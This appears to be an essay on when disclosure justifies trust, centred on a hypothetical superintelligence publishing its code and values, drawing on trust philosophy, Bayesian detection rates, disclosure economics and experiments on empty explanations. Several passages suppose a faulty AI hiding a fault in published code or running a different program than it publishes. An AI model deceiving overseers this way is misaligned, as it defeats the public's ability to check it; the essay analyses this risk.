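# When disclosure produces confidence without warrant

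## What disclosure is supposed to do for trust

Disclosure means making information about oneself available to others, whether or not they read or understand it. Companies publish accounts, governments release documents, and programmers post their code publicly. People often think better of a discloser (the person, institution or AI system that reveals the information) for being open, and they often have good reason to. But they can form this opinion before anyone has examined the material, or even when nobody is able to. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied how this happens and when the discloser deserves the credit.

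The problem is hardest in an imagined case where a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, publishes its complete source code and a statement of its values for anyone to download. The statement is short, clear and reassuring, but the code is so long and intricate that no human team can work out everything it would do. The public has to decide what to make of the disclosure, and most people will do so without opening either file.

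### From release to confidence

The usual argument that openness produces trust has four steps:

1. The discloser releases the material.
2. Evaluators inspect it. An evaluator is anyone who inspects what came out and could report a fault.
3. What the evaluators find reaches the public.
4. The public adjusts its confidence, that is, how strongly it believes that the discloser is trustworthy.

Suppose a charity publishes its accounts. An accountant reads them and notices that the director's brother owns the building the charity rents. A newspaper prints the story, and donors give elsewhere. If the accountant had found nothing wrong, donors would have had some reason to give more. Because of steps 2 and 3, donors' confidence depends on what is in the accounts, even if they never read them.

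But the public doesn't have to wait for steps 2 and 3. People hear about the release and go straight from step 1 to step 4, reasoning that only someone with nothing to hide would show everything. Suppose two superintelligences publish their code, one honest and the other with a serious fault buried in it. If no one can evaluate the code, the public's confidence rises by the same amount for both. Publishing would still be some evidence against a serious fault if faulty systems were less likely to publish. Whether they are depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that evaluators would find a serious fault in the disclosed material and make it known, if there were one. A faulty system that expected a rate near zero would risk almost nothing by publishing.

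The evaluation step also fails in much more ordinary settings. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen imagines an economist who dumps spreadsheets on a public server. The information is technically available, but only another economist could use it to decide anything. Nguyen does not blame this on poor education. A nuclear scientist is probably a novice in medicine and carpentry, and even a public made up entirely of experts would, as a whole, be inexpert about most things.

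The public includes the economists too, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that diverse groups do well because they pool what their members know. Nguyen replies that pooling helps only if the group can recognise a good answer when a member offers one, and climate scientists cannot teach everyone enough statistics and modelling in the time that any real deliberation allows. In a simple vote, the people who understand the question would be heavily outnumbered. There may be nobody who understands the superintelligence's code.

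Institutions often try to repair the chain by translating the material into something outsiders can use, but the translation creates new problems. For much of its existence, Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, relied on one key figure, overhead, which is the money a charity spends internally on things like staff and administration. Donors could understand the figure quickly, and a low one looked like good management. Nguyen recounts that charities competed for better ratings by cutting these costs so far that their work suffered. Donors did receive an evaluation, but it favored some of the wrong charities.

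### Trust, reliance and warrant

The public's attitude to the discloser at step 4 needs a more exact description than "trust", because philosophers use that word for something narrower than expecting a good result. Much of the discussion goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which describes shoppers who rely on the people around them without trusting them. They go on buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves. They may have no choice, and they may count on fear of the new security guards to prevent another poisoning.

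Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been acting for their sake. Someone whose trust proves misplaced, however, can feel betrayed, so Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She adds that trusting usually means entrusting, in which A leaves something valued in B's care and allows B some discretion in looking after it. Good will alone does not make B worthy of this trust, since a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple may mean well but has still overstepped what the parents entrusted to him.

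Critics have objected that good will is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) offers an account of trust that doesn't depend on motives. In her example, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague who misjudges quantities regularly brings too much lunch to work, and someone else gets into the habit of eating the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague. If the two then come to enjoy eating together and make plans for the next day, the colleague has taken on something like a commitment, and failing to bring lunch calls for an apology. On this view, trusting and distrusting someone both involve believing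 that she has a commitment. We trust her if we rely on her to meet it, and distrust her if we don't.

The superintelligence publishes its source code and a statement of its values. Anyone able to follow the code can use it to predict what the system will do, and reliance requires only prediction. In the statement of values, the system asks the public to trust it. On Baier's account, it is claiming to have good will, and the claim may be false. On Hawley's account, it may also be making commitments, in which case the public can now trust or distrust it, whereas before the public could only rely on it or decline to. But making a commitment is easy and is no evidence that the system will keep it.

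Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between trust and reliance applies beyond individual people. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". Hawley herself doubted that the distinction applies to groups, as Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups*, and most disclosers so far have been groups such as firms, ministries and laboratories. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019), among other works, applies the commitment account to politics, using it to explain what it would be for citizens to trust those who govern them. The problem with disclosure does not depend on how this debate is settled, because people can count on a discloser for bad reasons whether they are trusting it or relying on it.

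Trustworthiness is a property of the discloser, while trust is an attitude that others take toward the discloser, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives three standards for trustworthiness in her part of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017): honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant task, and reliability in both. People may distrust a discloser that meets all three standards or trust one that meets none.

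The public's part in this is confidence, a belief that comes in degrees and can be compared with the evidence. Focusing on confidence avoids a dispute among philosophers about whether trusting someone involves believing that they will do what they are trusted to do. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car in the hope of making him responsible, without much expectation that he already is.

Warrant concerns that comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that the person trusted is in fact trustworthy. If the superintelligence is benign but the public believes so only because it published its code, the public's trust is well-grounded but not justified. If an investor checks everything that can be checked and still loses his savings to an ingenious fraud,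 his trust was justified but not well-grounded. Warranted confidence, in the sense that matters for disclosure, is the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports, so a lucky guess does not count.

Trust also conflicts with checking. Someone who follows a friend's car to make sure the friend drives straight home has stopped trusting the friend to do so. Baier compared trust to a delicate plant that may not survive having its roots inspected. Disclosure lets people check, and those who checked would need less trust because they would have evidence to rely on. If nobody checks, people remain as vulnerable as they were before the release, but they may now believe that someone has checked.

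### Well-placed trust, secrecy and deception

Public discussion of trust usually starts from its decline and asks how to restore it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill rejects this aim and argues that people should trust the trustworthy and no one else. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him too much, and he went on taking their money for almost two decades. Mistrust can also be misplaced. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the example of parents who kept their children from having the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles.

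Measuring how much people trust an institution cannot settle whether disclosure has done any good. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. These are attitudes to a type of person, held without regard to evidence. A patient may reasonably mistrust a particular doctor who has given poor care. Other people's trust does not establish trustworthiness either, since, as O'Neill points out, fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong. If a superintelligence's approval rating rose twenty points in the week after it published its code, the rise would show that public opinion had changed, but not whether the superintelligence was trustworthy.

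Evidence about trustworthiness itself is much harder to find. O'Neill explains that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, since an obvious fraud fails at once. Baier says that reasonable trust requires sound reasons to count on the other person's good will, but concedes that, failing that, it is enough to have no sound reason to expect hostility or indifference. The weaker condition suits strangers in a library, where long experience supports the assumption that they have come for the books. It gives little protection against a discloser skilled at concealment, who would make sure there were no visible grounds for suspicion.

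O'Neill's best-known remarks on openness come from her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. Her argument there rests on the difference between secrecy, which is keeping information back, and deception, which is leading someone to believe something false. In her essay *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* she allows that transparency is an effective antidote to secrecy. It does not follow that transparency remedies deception, and in the lectures she argues that it can make deception worse. People who know that everything they write will become public may be less candid and may "massage the truth", as she puts it in a passage that Nguyen quotes. Head teachers write references that reveal nothing, and official reports play down whatever is sensitive.

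O'Neill words this argument about incentives cautiously, and the passage does not measure how often publicity has the effect. Nguyen finds the argument "deadly accurate" but thinks it understates the harm, because experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may go beyond inventing reasons and start doing only what outsiders will understand. Bowen (2025) reviewed the literature in *Why risky and amoral 'transparency' fails as a lone ethical concept* and found similar misgivings about transparency among scholars in various disciplines beyond philosophy.

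The argument applies more strongly to the superintelligence's statement of values than to its code. The statement is the kind of text O'Neill had in mind, which an author writes knowing the public will read it, and publishing it doesn't make it sincere. Code is harder to slant because a program has to work. A deceiver would have to hide the fault in the code, or publish one program and run another. Only an evaluator could catch either deception, so the extra protection code offers over a statement depends on step 2.

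### The case for openness

None of this shows that secrecy would be better, and there are strong arguments for openness. The oldest is about power. The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that power corrupts those who hold it, so lawmakers should presume that every official is disposed to wrongdoing. Officials have less room for wrongdoing when they must always act in public view. Because disclosers can't know in advance who will read what, even material that few people read may keep them honest. O'Neill accepts part of this argument in her 2017 briefing, agreeing that transparency creates some incentive to meet expected standards.

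Louis Brandeis, an American lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, gave the argument for disclosure its most famous image in 1913, when he compared publicity to sunlight, the best of disinfectants. He was criticizing the commissions that investment bankers took on the securities they sold. He thought bankers should have to print the figures in large type in the notices that reached investors, rather than just file them with an official, so that investors could read them and refuse to buy.

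Programmers who work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, argue for disclosure on the practical ground that more readers find more faults. Eric Raymond's slogan for this is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Cryptographers likewise publish their ciphers and invite attacks on them, and they trust a cipher that has withstood years of attempts more than one that no outsider has seen. Nguyen notes that a major purpose of open source is re-use, so many programmers have a motive to read the code because they need it for their own projects. In both the sunlight argument and the open-source argument, disclosure leads to justified confidence only if capable people actually look.

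The argument from the public's right to know supports disclosure whether or not it builds trust. People are entitled to information about whoever exercises power over them, and freedom-of-information laws in many countries give citizens a legal claim to official documents without requiring them to say how they will use them. A citizen's demand for a file on this ground would stand even if the contents destroyed trust. On the same ground, the public could insist that a superintelligence publish its code even if nobody alive could evaluate it. Evaluators may improve, but they can't evaluate code that has been withheld.

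## When disclosure justifies confidence

A discloser's willingness to publish and the absence of complaints afterward both give the public evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief based on evidence, gives the weight each deserves.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, 75% means odds of 3, and 10% means odds of 1/9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by a ratio: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. For a disclosure in which nobody reports a fault, this gives

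odds of trustworthiness = prior odds × (dT / dU) × (1 − f) / (1 − e)

where

- the prior odds are the odds that the discloser is trustworthy, given everything known before the disclosure;
- dT is the chance that a trustworthy discloser would publish, and dU the chance that an untrustworthy one would;
- e is the detection rate, so 1 − e is the chance that a serious fault goes unreported;
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that evaluators report a serious fault in material that has none, so 1 − f is the chance that sound material escapes accusation.

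The last fraction measures how strongly the evaluators' silence counts as evidence that a discloser is sound. If they accused sound disclosers as often as faulty ones, f would equal e, the fraction would be 1, and their silence would be no evidence either way.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 charities and half of them are trustworthy, so the prior is 50%. All of them publish their accounts, so dT equals dU. Evaluators never accuse a trustworthy charity, so f is zero.

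If the detection rate e is 0.9, evaluators expose 90 of the 100 untrustworthy charities. That leaves 110 charities with a clean record, 100 of them trustworthy, so a donor should be 91% confident in any charity with a clean record. If e is 0.1, evaluators expose only 10, and 100 of the remaining 190 are trustworthy, so she should be 53% confident. If e is zero, her confidence should stay at 50%, as it was before the accounts came out.

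A donor who believes that e is 0.9 when it is really 0.1 will be 91% confident when the evidence supports only 53%. Her reasoning is correct, but she is wrong about the evaluators. She can't easily discover the mistake from the charity's record, because a clean record looks the same whether e is high or low. Counting scandals across the sector wouldn't settle it either, because ten exposures could mean that evaluators caught nearly all of 11 bad charities or a tenth of 100.

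The confidence a clean record supports also depends on the prior. If only one charity in ten is trustworthy, a clean record supports 53% confidence when e is 0.9 and 11% when it is 0.1, so the same mistake about e now changes the result by 42 percentage points.

| Prior | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

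The detection rate can be 0.1 even when evaluators are competent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone qualified looks at the right part of the material, a 50% chance that this person spots the fault, and a 40% chance that the finding then reaches the public. Multiplying these gives 0.1.

The calculation also assumes that an untrustworthy discloser's fault appears in the published material, but a charity, for example, might keep a second set of books. If half of untrustworthy disclosers had a fault that inspection could reveal, evaluators who caught 90% of visible faults would expose only 45% of the untrustworthy. From a prior of 50%, a clean record would then support about 65% confidence instead of 91%.

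### Publishing as a signal

So far the trustworthy and the untrustworthy have been equally likely to publish. If the untrustworthy tend to hold back, publishing is itself evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose that the trustworthy are three times as likely to publish as the untrustworthy, so that dT/dU is 3, and that e is 0.9. From a prior of 50%, the odds become 1 × 3 × 10 = 30, which corresponds to a confidence of 97%. If 90% of the trustworthy and 30% of the untrustworthy publish, a refusal multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7 and lowers confidence from 50% to about 13%.

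But the ratio of 3 depends on e. An untrustworthy discloser who publishes gains G if the fault stays hidden and loses L if it comes out. On average, the discloser benefits from publishing if (1 − e) × G is greater than e × L, which means that e must be below G/(G + L). If L is four times G, the threshold is 0.2, so the discloser will publish when e is 0.1 and stay silent when e is 0.9.

Disclosers have different amounts at stake, so dU rises gradually as e falls and more of the untrustworthy find the risk worth taking. When e reaches zero, the risk is gone and everyone who would gain from looking open publishes. dU then equals dT, and both fractions in the formula equal 1, so a public that started at 50% should stay there. If it still believed that only the honest dare to publish, and kept the ratio of 3, it would reach 75% on no evidence. If it also still believed that e was 0.9, it would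 reach 97%.

Strictly, dU depends on the detection rate that the untrustworthy discloser expects, while the last fraction depends on the actual rate. An embezzler who overrates the auditors may keep the accounts private even though the auditors would have missed the theft. Publishing would then be informative despite poor checking. The public can't rely on this, though, because the embezzler knows where the theft is and how well it is hidden, and so can usually judge the chance of getting caught better than the public can.

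### Why sellers reveal what buyers can verify

The belief that people keep quiet only when they have something to hide has a respectable basis in economics. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and been paid more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well give the exact number.

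Economists call this unravelling. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) reports an experiment on it. A sender draws a number from 1 to 5 and wants others to guess high. If every sender stayed silent, the sensible guess would be 3, so a sender with a 5 reveals it. The average of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too, and so on down to 1, where the sender has nothing to gain or lose. In the experiment the process stopped early, because people guessed too high when senders stayed silent and some senders hid numbers they should have revealed.

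Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best reply is to disclose everything that matters to them.

When unravelling is complete, almost all sellers disclose, both good and bad. Buyers therefore learn very little about a seller from the fact of disclosure and must look at what was disclosed. People who hear "they published everything" and conclude "so they must be honest" accept the conclusion of this argument without its premises. In these models, buyers can check the seller's claims at little or no cost. Milgrom points out that in his model they can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

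He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. This buyer stays rational by remaining suspicious of whatever he hasn't read, rather than being reassured by the size of the release.

Unravelling also fails if silence has an innocent explanation. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller who occasionally gets inconclusive results about quality. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad results or inconclusive ones, so they pay somewhat too much for a poor product.

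Sometimes information is too hard for anyone to verify. Grossman's example is a doctor who might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. He could easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but the patient can't check that. Grossman concludes that if sellers have no other way to show quality, buyers will treat them all as identical, and the best will earn no more than the worst.

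Grossman's remedy is a warranty, which depends on an event that both sides can observe later, such as a breakdown. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to its buyer if it works and $4,000 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays the buyer $6,000 after a breakdown. A seller whose cars fail 5% of the time expects to pay out $300 a car, and one whose cars fail half the time expects to pay $3,000. In his model, a rational buyer refuses anything less than full cover, because only a seller of poor cars would profit from offering less. Both sellers therefore offer the full warranty. The buyer never finds out which kind of seller he has, but he is equally well off either way. This works only if the failure is visible when it happens and the seller is still there to pay for it.

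### Cheap talk

Grossman and Milgrom let sellers withhold information but not lie. The other main approach to direct communication, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, goes back to a 1982 model in which the speaker can say anything. Economists call this cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such talk can still convey something, but only coarsely, and that it can convey more when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of one of the theorems and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

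The standard version, set out in full in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), shows why. An adviser knows a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on exactly that value, but the adviser would like the listener to act on a slightly higher one, say by 0.1. Precise reports can't work, because the adviser would add 0.1 to each one and the listener would know it.

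Two vague messages do work, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The listener responds with the midpoints of those ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who knows that the value is exactly 0.3 wants the listener to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so he has no reason to prefer one message. Advisers with lower values prefer the low message and those with higher values prefer the high one, so they all tell the truth. With a third message, some advisers would have a reason to lie. If the adviser's bias were 0.25 or more, no message could be informative.

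A discloser seeking trust is in a worse position than this adviser, because it wants the public to trust it whether or not it deserves trust. In Wolitzky's example of cheap talk failing completely, the speaker always wants the listener to accept, so the message is uninformative in every equilibrium. Honest and dishonest disclosers would both say "trust me", so hearing it should not change the public's estimate of whether the discloser is honest. For the superintelligence's statement of values, dT equals dU, and e is zero as long as nobody can check the statement against anything.

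Some statements are still credible. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky retells, a seller wants the buyer to take one of two goods and doesn't care which. If he says which is better, the buyer can believe him, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A discloser might similarly be credible about which of its two systems has the weaker safeguards. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. If the seller earned slightly more on one good, he would presumably recommend that one. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin reject both the view that ordinary talk generally works and the view that nobody should ever believe it.

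How much published source code differs from cheap talk depends on the detection rate, e. A discloser who hides a fault in the code faces an expected loss of e × L from exposure, which shrinks as e falls. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a speaker who can use both free talk and messages in which misreporting is costly. As the costs of misreporting approach zero, the model approaches pure cheap talk. So if e is near zero, publishing a million lines of code gives the public about as much reason for confidence as a press release does.

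### Trust that would change if the discloser did

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets a related standard for trust in AI. It follows Hawley in tying trust to commitments, which it calls contracts, such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. The paper proposes testing this by measuring the user's trust, changing how trustworthy the model really is, for instance by handicapping it, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

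Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a generous budget pays for both. But if someone secretly made the model worse without changing the interface, the user would trust it just as much. The same is true of a public that is confident only because the code is available.

This idea explains what is wrong with the superintelligence case at e = 0, but it is a different standard from warranted confidence in the sense of Bayes' rule. The test of Jacovi and colleagues detects whether trust responds to the facts, and a public's trust can respond to them and still be far too high. With a prior of 50%, everyone publishing and no false alarms, a public that correctly believes e to be 0.1 has 53% confidence in a sound discloser. If a faulty discloser replaces the sound one, an exposure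 reduces confidence to zero one time in ten, so average confidence falls by about 5 points. A public that wrongly believes e to be 0.9 starts at 91%, and its average confidence falls by about 9 points under the same replacement. The overconfident public does better on the test because it has more confidence to lose.

Confidence can also be warranted under Bayes' rule but not on the causal definition. A newcomer to a town where nearly all bakers are honest has good evidence for trusting the one on the corner. But her trust wouldn't change if a dishonest baker quietly took over the shop, so on the causal definition it was never warranted. Under Bayes' rule, it is warranted until she gets evidence of the change.

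Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and judge that reasoning sound by her own standards. Someone who doesn't know what sound reasoning looks like in an expert task can't gain trust this way, however simple the model is. Extrinsic trust, which they describe as trust in the evaluation scheme, comes from the model's behaviour, tested on cases or judged by experts. Almost everyone's confidence in a published technical system will have to be extrinsic, so it is only as good as the evaluation.

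### If the public has no numbers

One objection is that no real public has a prior of 50% or believes that e is 0.9. Most people have never considered how likely a stranger would be to find a fault in somebody's code, and there are no past cases of a system like the superintelligence from which to estimate a prior.

The objection correctly describes how people think, but the formula is a standard for judging confidence and doesn't require anyone to calculate. Much of it also applies without specifying a prior. Milgrom defines neutral news as news that leaves every possible prior unchanged, and shows that this happens exactly when the news is equally likely whatever the truth. Good news is news that becomes more likely as the truth gets better, and it should raise confidence from any starting point short of certainty. One of his examples is a period in which a system of unknown reliability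 runs without failing. A disclosure that everyone would make and nobody can check is neutral news. If the superintelligence publishes such a disclosure, neither optimists nor pessimists about it should change their level of confidence.

Uncertainty about e is also manageable in a single case. Someone who thinks e is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 should use the average, 0.5, which raises a prior of 50% to 67%. If someone knows only that e is at most 0.1, the disclosure justifies raising the same prior by at most 3 points.

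Disagreement about e is harder to resolve. Two people with the same prior, one sure that e is 0.9 and the other that it is 0.1, will end up 38 points apart on the same evidence. The formula can't be used to determine which of them is right, so somebody has to measure the detection rate.

People who disagree about the discloser may still agree that the measuring and checking are worth doing. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly speaking, when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to his own view. Suppose a believer is 90% confident in a discloser and a sceptic 10%, and both accept that an inspection has a detection rate of 0.9 and no false alarms. The believer expects the inspection to raise the sceptic's confidence to about 48% on average, and the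 sceptic expects it to lower the believer's to about 19%, so each has a reason to want it. If the detection rate were 0.1, the believer would expect the sceptic to move from 10% to only about 11%.

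## Why explanations nobody can check still raise trust

By Bayes' rule, a disclosure that everyone would make and nobody can check should not change confidence. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people behave this way. They give one group an explanation that conveys nothing or misdescribes how a result came about, give another group no explanation, and compare how willing each group is to go along. The group with the explanation is often more willing, but most of the experiments are small and some have found no difference.

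### The photocopier experiment

The design comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment on 120 adults using a library copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Just before each person put in the money, an experimenter asked to go first. With some people, the experimenter made only the request. With others, the experimenter also gave a real reason, being in a rush. With the rest, the experimenter gave the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier. Langer and colleagues called this last reason placebic, meaning that it has the form of an explanation but conveys no information.

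The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The request counted as small if the person at the machine had more pages than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

| Request | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern, arguing that people follow scripts in familiar situations. If someone asks for a small favour and gives a reason, people agree without examining the reason. A larger favour interrupts the habit, and people start to consider the reason.

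Langer and colleagues looked for the same habit in people's response to letters by posting a pointless five-question survey to 40 physicians and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. Physicians returned it 55% of the time when the covering letter took a form they were used to, such as a signed request, and 32% of the time when it didn't. The other group returned it 20% of the time when the letter took one of those forms and 37% when it didn't. Langer and colleagues suggested that office workers are used to a different kind of letter, which may be right, but they thought of this only after seeing the result.

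The evidence for the copier result is also weaker than its fame suggests. For small requests, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with nine of 15 given no reason. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculated that this 33-point gap has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just large enough to stand out from chance variation. The evidence that the gap depends on the size of the favour is weaker still. When small and large requests are pooled, agreement is 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. A recent business book nevertheless reported that the empty reason worked as well as the real one, which was true only of small requests.

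*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports four studies using the same kind of request. In one, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when she or he claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original results, though Folkes had changed some of the conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This is more defensible than the popular version, but it can't be used to predict when people will be mindful.

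The experiment measured compliance rather than confidence, since people can let a stranger copy five pages without judging whether she is honest. Its lasting contribution was the comparison between an empty reason and no reason, which later researchers applied to software.

### Empty explanations in an app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) built a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described what the app was calculating and how certain it was.

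Nine of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Eight people in the placebic group also felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, although nobody had told them anything about it. Six people in the real-explanation group felt the same, four of them strongly.

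The app recommended salad for lunch, against the mother's taste. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other two groups. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results. If explanations had no effect, all four salad-choosers in a comparison of two groups would still fall in the same group about 9% of the time, so the meal choices are suggestive at most. The ratings point the same way, but they come from a small, unusual set of people using an app with little at stake.

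### A random classifier with convincing reasons

A larger experiment examined what happens when the system is bad, the explanation misrepresents it and the user can't tell. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, told participants that they were helping to label data with a machine-learning system called SAL3. SAL3 actually produced its answers at random, and the researchers then picked cases so that it was right exactly half the time, which is chance level on a yes-or-no question.

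Each participant answered eight questions from two of three subjects: whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, and whether water from a given source was safe to drink. Sadeghi and colleagues chose subjects that people know a little about, and left out cases with extreme values that would have made the answer obvious. They randomly assigned participants to a control group, which saw only SAL3's answers, or a treatment group, which also saw an explanation of each answer. Participants saw the data, answered, and rated their confidence. Then they saw SAL3's answer, decided whether to keep or change their own, and rated their confidence again. At the end they said how much they trusted the system.

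The explanations came in two forms. Feature-based explanations cited similar cases in the data, for example that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk of stroke. Counterfactual explanations listed which values would have had to differ for SAL3 to give the opposite answer. The figures about similar cases were accurate, but SAL3 had used none of this information, so both forms misdescribed how it reached its answers.

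Sadeghi and colleagues had 162 participants after removing incomplete and careless responses. They reported the effects as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome with an explanation by the odds without one. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to SAL3's answer after first disagreeing | 2.18 | 1.04 to 4.56 |
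| Higher confidence in one's final answer | 2.06 | 1.04 to 4.07 |
| Stronger agreement with "I trust the system" | 2.68 | 1.36 to 5.31 |
| Stronger trust in SAL3 to finish the labelling alone | 1.98 | 1.05 to 3.72 |

If 40% of people would have switched to SAL3's answer without an explanation, an odds ratio of 2.18 means that about 59% would switch with one. But the intervals are wide, and three begin just above 1, so the true effects could be very small or more than twice the estimates.

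Participants who were sure of their first answer rarely switched. Sadeghi and colleagues' statistical model estimated that they switched about 10% of the time without an explanation and 14% with one, compared with 71% and 87% for those with no confidence. The researchers had expected explanations to sway the least confident people most, but found no significant evidence of this. Explanations increased switching most among people who were fairly confident, from under 25% to over 50%.

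Agreement also raised participants' confidence, and by much more than explanations did. When SAL3 happened to give the answer a participant had already chosen, the odds of higher final confidence rose almost tenfold (odds ratio 9.91, interval 6.72 to 14.59). SAL3's answers were random, so its agreement was no evidence that the participant was right, but participants didn't know that.

SAL3's explanations were more informative than Langer's "because I have to make copies". SAL3 gave a feature-based explanation only if at least 60% of the most similar cases had the outcome it had picked, and otherwise gave a counterfactual one. In the twelve cases that the researchers chose, SAL3 was right in four of the six with a feature-based explanation and two of the six with a counterfactual one. A very alert participant could have used this difference to decide when to trust SAL3, but the difference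 was no reason to trust it more overall, as the group with explanations did.

The experiment shows that people who can't judge an answer may trust its source more when the answer comes with reasons, even if the source never used those reasons. Because no group received genuine explanations, the experiment doesn't show whether misleading ones are equally persuasive.

### Why a feeling of understanding ends inquiry

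Psychologists have found that people are poor at noticing when they can't assess an explanation, so one they can't check may still convince them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to explain step by step how a device works, and then to rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered while writing that they couldn't fill in the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

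The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films. Someone who tries to name the capital of Brazil finds out at once whether she can. An explanation has no clear end, since every part of a lock can be explained in terms of smaller parts, and people rarely have to give a full explanation. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people mistake what they can see in a device for what they already know about it. A person looking at a lock can work out some of how it works on the spot, and supposes she knew it all along.

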